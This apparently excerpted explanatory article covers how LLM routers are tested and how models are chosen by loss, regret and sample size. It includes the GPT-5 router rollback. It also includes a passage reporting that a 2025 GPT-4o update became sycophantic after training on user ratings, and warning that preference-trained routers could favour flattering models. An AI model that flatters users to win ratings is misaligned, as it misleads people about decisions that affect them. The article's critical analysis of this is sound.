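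On the RouteJudge website, a user enters a request and a budget, and every router in the test recommends a model. The two models with the most recommendations answer the request. The user sees the answers without the models' names and picks one, declares a tie or rejects both. Each router that recommended the winning model gets credit.

By 8 June 2026, the site had collected 109 votes on 19 routers. The routers' win rates ranged from 18% to 80%, but many of these differences could be luck. With 25 comparisons, for example, a 64% win rate has a margin of error of about 19 points. Lai and colleagues call the results a snapshot.

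The design has two problems that more votes would not fix. The site hides each model's cost and waiting time until after the vote, so people judge the answer without weighing it against the wait. When only one router recommends the best model, that router usually gets no credit, because its choice never reaches the user.

Zhang, Mehradfar and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging Uncertainty Estimation for Efficient LLM Routing*, consider people's ratings too subjective and inconsistent to train on. They found that a router trained on more votes could even get worse. Their Confidence-Driven LLM Router learns from how consistent each model's answers are. For each training question, they sample several answers from each model, group the ones that mean the same thing, and calculate the semantic entropy:

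$$SE = -\frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{i=1}^{|C|} \ln p(C_i \mid x)$$

Here $|C|$ is the number of groups and $p(C_i \mid x)$ is the probability of group $i$. A model that alternates between "12" and "twelve" has a semantic entropy of zero, because both answers belong to the same group. A model that answers "12" 60% of the time and "14" 40% of the time has one of 0.71. The model with the lower semantic entropy counts as the winner for that question unless the two models' values are close, and the router learns to predict the winner.

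On MT Bench, the best version had to send 27% of requests to GPT-4 to close half the gap between the weak and strong models. Random choice needed 51%, and the best router trained on votes needed 56%. But Ong and colleagues had reported 25% for their own best vote-trained router on the same test, so the comparison depends heavily on how the routers are built.

Zhang and colleagues also report that people would prefer their router's answers, but the ratings came from a language model rather than people. It judged answers to school mathematics problems and scored the router 0.2 to 0.3 points above RouteLLM. Consistency is an imperfect sign of quality, since a model that always gives the same wrong answer has a semantic entropy of zero.

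### The GPT-5 router

OpenAI tried routing with user signals on a much larger scale when it launched GPT-5 in August 2025. ChatGPT began to choose automatically between a fast model and a reasoning model. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5* (2025), the router considered the type of conversation, its complexity, the need for tools and any explicit request to think hard. OpenAI kept training it on measured correctness, how often people preferred each response and when they switched models. Switching takes some effort, so it probably reflects a real preference, but people switch only if they suspect that another model would do better.

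Fortune (2025) reports that many users blamed the router for GPT-5's disappointing performance. According to The Decoder's *ChatGPT users can now toggle Auto, Fast, and Thinking modes*, OpenAI soon added manual "Fast" and "Thinking" modes beside "Auto", though its chief executive, Sam Altman, expected most users to want Auto. The Decoder later reported that some users had also suspected OpenAI of sending expensive requests to cheaper models to save money. This is the conflict in Mahmood's model, but users could not check whether OpenAI was doing this.

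On 11 December 2025, OpenAI removed automatic model switching for people on its free and cheapest paid plans and made the fast GPT-5.2 Instant their default. OpenAI said in its release note, quoted in Croma's *ChatGPT Free and Go tiers now use the fastest models by default*, that it made the change "to maximise choice". Gizmodo's *OpenAI Defaults Free Users to Cheapest Model to Cut Back on Costs* attributed it to cost-cutting.

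*OpenAI Rolls Back Model Router for Free ChatGPT Users* (2025) reports that the router raised free users' use of reasoning models from under 1% to 7% but reduced the number of daily ChatGPT users. It concludes that users preferred speed to quality, so many of them may have been more like Mahmood's interpreter than the translator.

But a fall in daily users is weak evidence that the slower answers served people badly. A user may not come back that day because the first answer was complete, or may return several times because a quick answer was wrong. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5 router rollback shows why AI requires unlearning old habits* argues that people wrongly expect faster answers to be better, and that OpenAI should have corrected that expectation. The rollback also saved OpenAI money, so its motives are hard to tell apart.

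OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026) record that it shortened GPT-5.2's default thinking time in January because it had observed that users preferred faster responses. In March, it moved automatic switching into a settings menu. OpenAI's *Improving GPT-5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* (2026) describes how, by August, paying users could set the amount of thinking with a slider and free users had a "Think" button.

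Manual control lets the user act on how long she is willing to wait, which only she knows. But she also has to judge which questions need more thought, and she won't press the button if she doesn't realise her question is hard. It may be better to make the choice less important. Since October 2026, GPT-6 has been able to begin answering while it is still thinking, which shortens the wait without giving up the extra reasoning.

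### Liking an answer and benefiting from it

In late April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then one of ChatGPT's main models, and withdrew the update within days. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) attribute the withdrawal to overly agreeable responses, a behavior researchers call sycophancy. In May 2025, OpenAI traced the problem partly to a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. This looks like another case of Goodhart's law.

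OpenAI later reported that GPT-5 gave sycophantic replies to less than 6% of prompts designed to provoke them, down from 14.5%. It also acknowledged that reducing sycophancy can make users less satisfied. A router trained only on preferences could therefore learn to favour the most flattering model in its pool, even if the models themselves didn't change.

Suppose a woman asks for an opinion on her plan to open a café. One reply praises the plan, and another warns that the rent would take half of her expected revenue. She may prefer the praise that evening and wish a year later that she had seen the warning, but a vote taken immediately records only her first reaction.

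Research on these later effects is still at an early stage. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) followed people who talked to an AI over a month. Versions that sought a relationship with the user improved people's mood by about 2.5 percentage points more than versions that avoided one. This effect shrank with repeated conversations and brought no lasting gain in psychological or social health. The paper suggests that emotional conversations may take up time people could spend better, rather than harming them directly.

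*Tailored to you* (2026) summarises related experiments. Cheng and colleagues found that language models gave more sycophantic advice than people did, and that such advice can make people less inclined to act for others' benefit. Luettgau and colleagues found that people report following an AI's advice on health, careers and relationships after a 20-minute conversation. So flattering advice can affect what people do after they have rated it.

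Researchers disagree about how far to trust preferences. Lai and colleagues treat them as the right test of a router. Their case is strong for a poem or the tone of a letter, because the user is the best judge and sees the result at once. Mahmood also defers to users, but on how much they value completing the task rather than how much they like a reply. OpenAI combines preferences with measured correctness and sometimes sets them aside. In 2025, for example, its router sent conversations showing signs of acute distress to reasoning models until OpenAI had trained its faster model to handle them equally well.

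Bean and colleagues call for tests with real users, but they scored participants against doctors' judgements rather than on their satisfaction. This scoring seems right for medicine, where people ask because they cannot judge the answer themselves. Participants in the trial were hardly better than chance at choosing among the models' suggestions, so their votes would have been poor evidence of which model was right.

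## How can one test whether loss is good enough for a given choice?

The most direct test is to pick a model by loss, then grade every candidate on real requests and measure how much worse the chosen model does than the best one. This takes a few hundred requests and a reliable way to grade answers. Before building a router, a team should also check whether even a perfect one would beat the best single model by a useful margin.

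Suppose a developer at a software company is choosing one of five open models to answer customers' support questions, and each solved question saves the company 20 cents. She should write down the intended use, the candidates and the value of a solved question before she sees any results, so that she can't adjust them later to suit a favourite. The list of candidates matters because loss may rank a broad range of models well and still fail to distinguish five similar ones.

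### Comparable losses

She should score all five models on the same text, in bits per byte because their tokenisers differ. Magnusson and colleagues' rules for *Paloma* add three precautions:

- The models must not have seen the text in training. Magnusson and colleagues trained their own models, so they could delete any training document that shared a paragraph with the test text. Someone comparing finished models can't do this, and should use text written after the models' training data ends.
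- The program must feed the text to every model in the same way. Cutting long documents into shorter pieces, for example, raises the loss because it removes context.
- Each kind of text needs a large enough sample. *Paloma* aims for 100,000 tokens for each of its 546 kinds.

She should also report the loss for each kind of text separately. Suppose a test collection is 95% web pages and 5% support emails:

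| | Web pages | Support emails | Whole collection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1, bits per byte | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.705 |
| Model 2, bits per byte | 0.71 | 0.65 | 0.707 |

Model 1 has the better average, but Model 2 is far better at predicting the emails.

The choice of text can reverse the apparent link between loss and ability. Magnusson and colleagues trained six models of 1 billion parameters on different collections and ranked them by loss on 16 sources of text. The rank correlation between loss and score on HellaSwag, the test of plausible continuations, should be close to −1 if loss is a good measure. It ranged from −0.83 for pages from 100 popular websites to +0.94 for RedPajama. The RedPajama figure is probably due in part to the model trained only on filtered web pages, which had the perplexity of 391,171 on academic papers full of typesetting code. These correlations are a good reason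 not to rely on a single source of text, but they are too noisy to show which source to use, since there were only six models and their order on HellaSwag changed a lot from one saved version to the next.

### Real requests and graded answers

Next, the developer collects real support questions, has each model answer all of them and grades the answers without knowing which model wrote them. The grade should reflect what she cares about, in this case whether the answer solved the customer's problem.

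If a language model judges the answers, someone choosing between models should also grade a sample by hand to see how often the judge is wrong. Suppose the judge accepts 90% of good answers and 20% of bad ones, and it accepts 69% of a model's answers overall. If the true share of good answers is $a$, then $0.9a + 0.2(1-a) = 0.69$, so $a$ is 70%. The judge should be checked on each model separately, because it may grade one model's style more harshly than another's.

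Here are some invented results:

| Model | Bits per byte | Questions solved | Cost per question | Value after cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.58 | 82% | 3.0 cents | 13.4 cents |
| B | 0.60 | 84% | 1.0 cent | 15.8 cents |
| C | 0.61 | 79% | 0.5 cents | 15.3 cents |
| D | 0.64 | 75% | 0.2 cents | 14.8 cents |
| E | 0.70 | 66% | 0.1 cents | 13.1 cents |

Low loss has a rank correlation of 0.9 with questions solved, but only 0.4 with value after cost. Model A has the lowest loss, but choosing it has a regret of 2.4 cents per question, because B is worth that much more. A random pick would have an average regret of 1.3 cents. Loss leads to a bad choice here because A is expensive. If A cost 1 cent per question, the regret would fall to 0.4 cents.

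Regret is more useful than the correlation for this decision. With only five models, a random ranking would have a correlation of at least 0.4 about a quarter of the time. The correlation also falls when loss misorders models that nobody would choose. But the estimate of regret tends to be too high, since the model with the best results was probably a little lucky. She can avoid this by using half of the questions to find the best model and the other half to measure its lead.

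### How many requests are enough

Suppose she used 400 questions, and A and B had different results on 20% of them. B solved 44 questions that A didn't, and A solved 36 that B didn't, so B is ahead by 2 percentage points. If $d$ is the share of questions with different results, $g$ the gap and $n$ the number of questions, the 95% margin of error is

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{d - g^2}{n}} = 1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.2 - 0.02^2}{400}} \approx 0.044$$

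or 4.4 points. B's true lead could be anywhere from −2.4 to 6.4 points, so the test hasn't settled which model solves more questions.

But it has settled which one to use. B's lead in value is 2.4 cents per question, mostly because of its price, and an error of 4.4 points is worth only 0.9 cents. B's lead over C is 0.5 cents, which is smaller than that error, so if those two also differ on 20% of questions, that comparison is undecided.

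She would need about 3,900 questions to have an 80% chance of detecting a true 2-point gap in questions solved. Public leaderboards often fall short of this standard too. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (Kotawala, 2026) examined the top ten models on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with 12,032 questions. Four of the nine gaps between neighbouring models were too small for the test to detect reliably. Questions on the same subject tend to have similar results, and accounting for this raised the number to six. Support questions from the same customer cause the same problem, so 400 questions from 400 customers are better than 400 from 20.

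Giving both models the same questions makes the test more precise, because neither can get an easier set. If each model answered a different set of 400 questions, the margin between A and B would be 5.2 points instead of 4.4. In 40 comparisons from another leaderboard, using the same questions typically cut the number of questions needed by a little over half. Kotawala also warns about the common shortcut of taking the sample size from a standard calculator and reducing it to allow for the shared questions. With three of the five tools and formulas tested, this gave about half the number needed, for example 515 questions instead of 1,028.

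Asking each question several times can help even more, because a model may solve a question on one attempt and fail on the next, and averaging removes this noise. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, calculates the effect for HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems. To be statistically significant, a gap between two typical models must be about 11 points if one ignores that they answered the same problems, 8 points if one compares them problem by problem, and 2 to 4 points if one also averages over repeated answers. Repeating questions doesn't make up for having too few of them, though, because a different set might have favoured the other model.

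The formula leaves out some sources of error, such as the wording of the prompt and the choice of judge. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Messing that the standard errors in typical evaluations are 40% to 60% too small. If her standard error were 50% too small, the true margin would be 8.8 points.

### Rankings that reverse

If the company also wanted the model to write code, one overall ranking might not be enough. Kumar and Saminathan (2026) prove in *Task- and Session-Level Model Routing* that if one system beats another on one benchmark and loses to it on a second, no single score can rank the two systems in the same order as both benchmarks. The proof is about routers, but it applies equally to models and to loss. A model's loss on general text is a single score, so it can't match both rankings, but separate losses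 on different kinds of text can.

In one example, two routers called Aurelio and LiteLLM succeeded on 68.3% and 30.0% of tasks from RouterBench. On BFCL, which tests whether a model calls software tools correctly, LiteLLM led by 83.3% to 81.1%. That gap is well within the margin of error, so the ranking may not really reverse. Even if it does, LiteLLM would be the better choice only if RouterBench-type tasks made up less than about 5% of the user's work. A single score is fine once the user has decided how much each kind of task counts.

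### Comparing a router with simple rules

A router that chooses models by predicted loss needs the same kind of test. The test should compare it with always using the best single model, and with choosing at random between good models at the same total cost.

Kumar and Saminathan add a test of whether a router matches tasks to the right models. They shuffle the router's assignments, keeping the number of tasks sent to each model the same. If the router's own assignment does no better than most of the shuffled ones, there is no evidence that it matches tasks to models better than chance. A router can pass this test and still do worse than the random mix at equal cost if the models it chooses from are poor value.

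They tested four open-source routers on 290 tasks. Three sent all or nearly all tasks to models in the same price tier. Always using the middle tier scored the same as Aurelio, the best router overall, on three benchmarks and within 0.3 percentage points of it on the fourth. Only the vLLM Semantic Router varied its choices much, and it showed no significant advantage over shuffled assignments on any benchmark. The test ruled out a difference of more than 5 points in either direction on web navigation but was inconclusive on the other three benchmarks. The researchers chose some of the settings themselves, such as giving Aurelio only three sample requests per tier, which probably made it fall back on its default too often.

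### Whether routing could help at all

Before building a router, a developer can calculate how well a perfect one would do. She runs every model on the same requests and counts those that at least one model got right. The gap between this count and the number the best single model got right is the most that any router could gain, including one based on predicted loss.

Lee (2026), in *Most of the LLM Routing Gap Is Task Type*, decided in advance to consider building a router only if a perfect one would beat the best single model by at least 5 percentage points. Lee ran 14 models on 294 questions covering seven types of task in Korean, English and Hindi. To reduce the role of luck, Lee ran everything twice and counted an answer as correct only if the model was right both times. The best single model, Claude Opus 5, got 245 questions right, and a perfect router would have got 274, a gap of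 9.9 percentage points.

That was well above the threshold, but Lee still didn't build a router, because a much simpler method could capture most of the gap:

| Method | Correct answers | Share of the 29-question gap recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Best single model | 245 | |
| One fixed model per type of task | 266 | 21 |
| One fixed model per type and language | 268 | 23 |
| Perfect router | 274 | 29 |

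A learned router could gain at most six more questions, or 2%. On the second run, 5.4% of the individual results changed, even though Lee had used settings meant to make the models give the same results each time. A 2% gain would be hard to distinguish from such changes.

For actual use, Lee chose a different table of fixed models, which cost about half as much as the one that got 268 questions right. It got 262 right for $3.33, while Claude Opus 5 got 245 right for $7.69. But Lee chose the models in the table and measured its success on the same questions. Each combination of task and language had only 14 questions and 14 models to pick from, so luck was bound to affect some of the choices. Each type of task also came from a single dataset, so the table may partly reflect quirks of those datasets. The gain would probably be smaller on new questions.

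### How luck raises the ceiling

The score calculated for a perfect router is usually too high, because models can answer the same question differently on different attempts. Suppose two models each have a 50% chance of solving any question. A router has to choose a model before it sees an answer, so no router can do better than 50%. But if we record one answer from each model and count the questions that at least one model solved, the total is 75% when their successes are independent. Chen (2026) points out in *What Does a Routing Oracle Measure Under Stochastic Decoding?* that the total could be anywhere from 50%, if the models always succeed together, to 100%, if each succeeds exactly when the other fails.

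Recording more answers reduces the problem. One can then pick the model with the better record on each question and credit the perfect router with that record. The better record is still partly luck, which is the optimiser's curse again:

| Recorded answers per model | Apparent success of a perfect router |
|---|---|
| 1 | 75% |
| 2 | 69% |
| 10 | 59% |
| 50 | 54% |
| Unlimited | 50% |

Lee's rule of counting only answers that were right twice doesn't remove this bias. Under the rule, each of these two models would score 25% and a perfect router would score 44%, although routing between them is useless. The bias in Lee's study was probably much smaller, since only about 5% of results changed between runs.

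Chen measured the effect with 11 open models and 30 answers per question. Taking one answer from each model and counting a question as solved if any answer was right gave a higher score than choosing, for each question, the model most likely to be right. The difference was 0.4 points on school mathematics (GSM8K), 3.5 on competition mathematics (MATH-500) and 5.1 on graduate-level science questions (GPQA Diamond). On the science questions, luck alone would have passed a 5-point threshold. All of the difference came from questions that no model solved every time but at least two solved sometimes. These made up 13 of the 500 school mathematics questions and 73 of the 198 science questions.

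The possible gain can still be large after a correction for luck. In *The Capability Frontier*, Fowler, Smith and colleagues (2026) ran 21 models on 16 benchmarks, with ten answers per question. The best single model on each benchmark averaged 82.4%. A perfect router would average 91.7% if any correct answer counted, but 88.8% if it had to choose one model for each question in advance. About two thirds of the apparent gain remained after this correction, and the router made 54% fewer errors than the best single model, averaged over the benchmarks. The correction is uncertain, because Fowler and colleagues estimate that the bias shrinks predictably only from about 50 answers per question. A real router would also do worse than a perfect one, because it doesn't know each model's chance of success on each question.

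### A gap that a router cannot close

Two sets of questions can offer the same possible gain and still differ in how much of it a router can obtain. Lu, Kjorvezir and colleagues (2026), in *Routeability Before Routing*, propose a Routeability Audit Protocol that checks five things:

- how far a perfect router would beat the best single model
- how many models tie for the best result on each request
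- how well the text of a request predicts which models will do well on it
- how much regret a trained router has, and how much of the gap it closes
- whether the router can tell when it is unsure and should fall back on the best single model

They applied it to 66 models on four benchmarks. The table compares two of them, Omni-MATH, a set of very hard mathematics problems, and GPQA, with a simple router that predicts every model's score from the text of the question.

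| | GPQA | Omni-MATH |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect router's lead over the best single model | 19.3 points | 20.0 points |
| Models tied for best on a typical question | 55% | 36% |
| Questions with a single best model | 1.1% | 8.4% |
| Share of the gap that the router closed | −13.5% | 8.1% |

The negative figure means the router did worse than the best single model. Lu and colleagues suggest that ties are part of the reason. When half of the models get full marks on a question, the results give little basis for choosing one. Omni-MATH also gives partial credit, which separates the models better. Even there, the router led the best single model by only about 1.4 points, which was not statistically significant after the researchers corrected for multiple comparisons.

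The audit requires complete results for every model, so a developer still has to pay for those runs, but the audit can keep her from spending more on a router that is unlikely to work.

### When to skip the test and when to repeat it

Grading takes time, and loss alone is sometimes good enough. A developer can usually rely on it to compare saved versions of one model with the same training data and tokeniser, at least before post-training. She can also use it to cut a long list of base models to a few candidates, as long as she keeps those whose loss is only slightly higher than the lowest.

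In other cases, she can compare the cost of the test with the money at stake. If five models each answer 400 questions, grading the 2,000 answers at 50 cents each costs $1,000. If choosing by loss would cost her 2.4 cents per question, the test pays for itself after about 42,000 questions. A company that expects only 5,000 questions before it replaces the model would do better to skip the test. She won't know beforehand how much choosing by loss would cost her, but she can grade 50 questions first. The margin of error would be about 12 points, which is small enough to reveal a very bad choice.

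A price change doesn't require a new test, because she can recalculate the last column of her table. If customers start asking different kinds of questions, she can reweight the existing results, provided she recorded them by type and no new types have appeared. She does need new answers when a provider updates a model or when she adds one to the list. Such changes can also alter her conclusions about routing. When Lu and colleagues removed all of OpenAI's models from their pool, the conclusion about Omni-MATH changed, although removing any single model did not change it.

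Before concluding that an updated model is worse, she should find out how much the results vary when nothing has changed. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* does this by comparing two sets of answers from the same model. If 5% of the results on her 400 questions change between identical runs, as in Lee's study, the total score will usually change by no more than about 2 points. A drop of 1 point after an update is therefore no reason to switch models, but a drop of 5 points probably means the model has become worse at her customers' questions.
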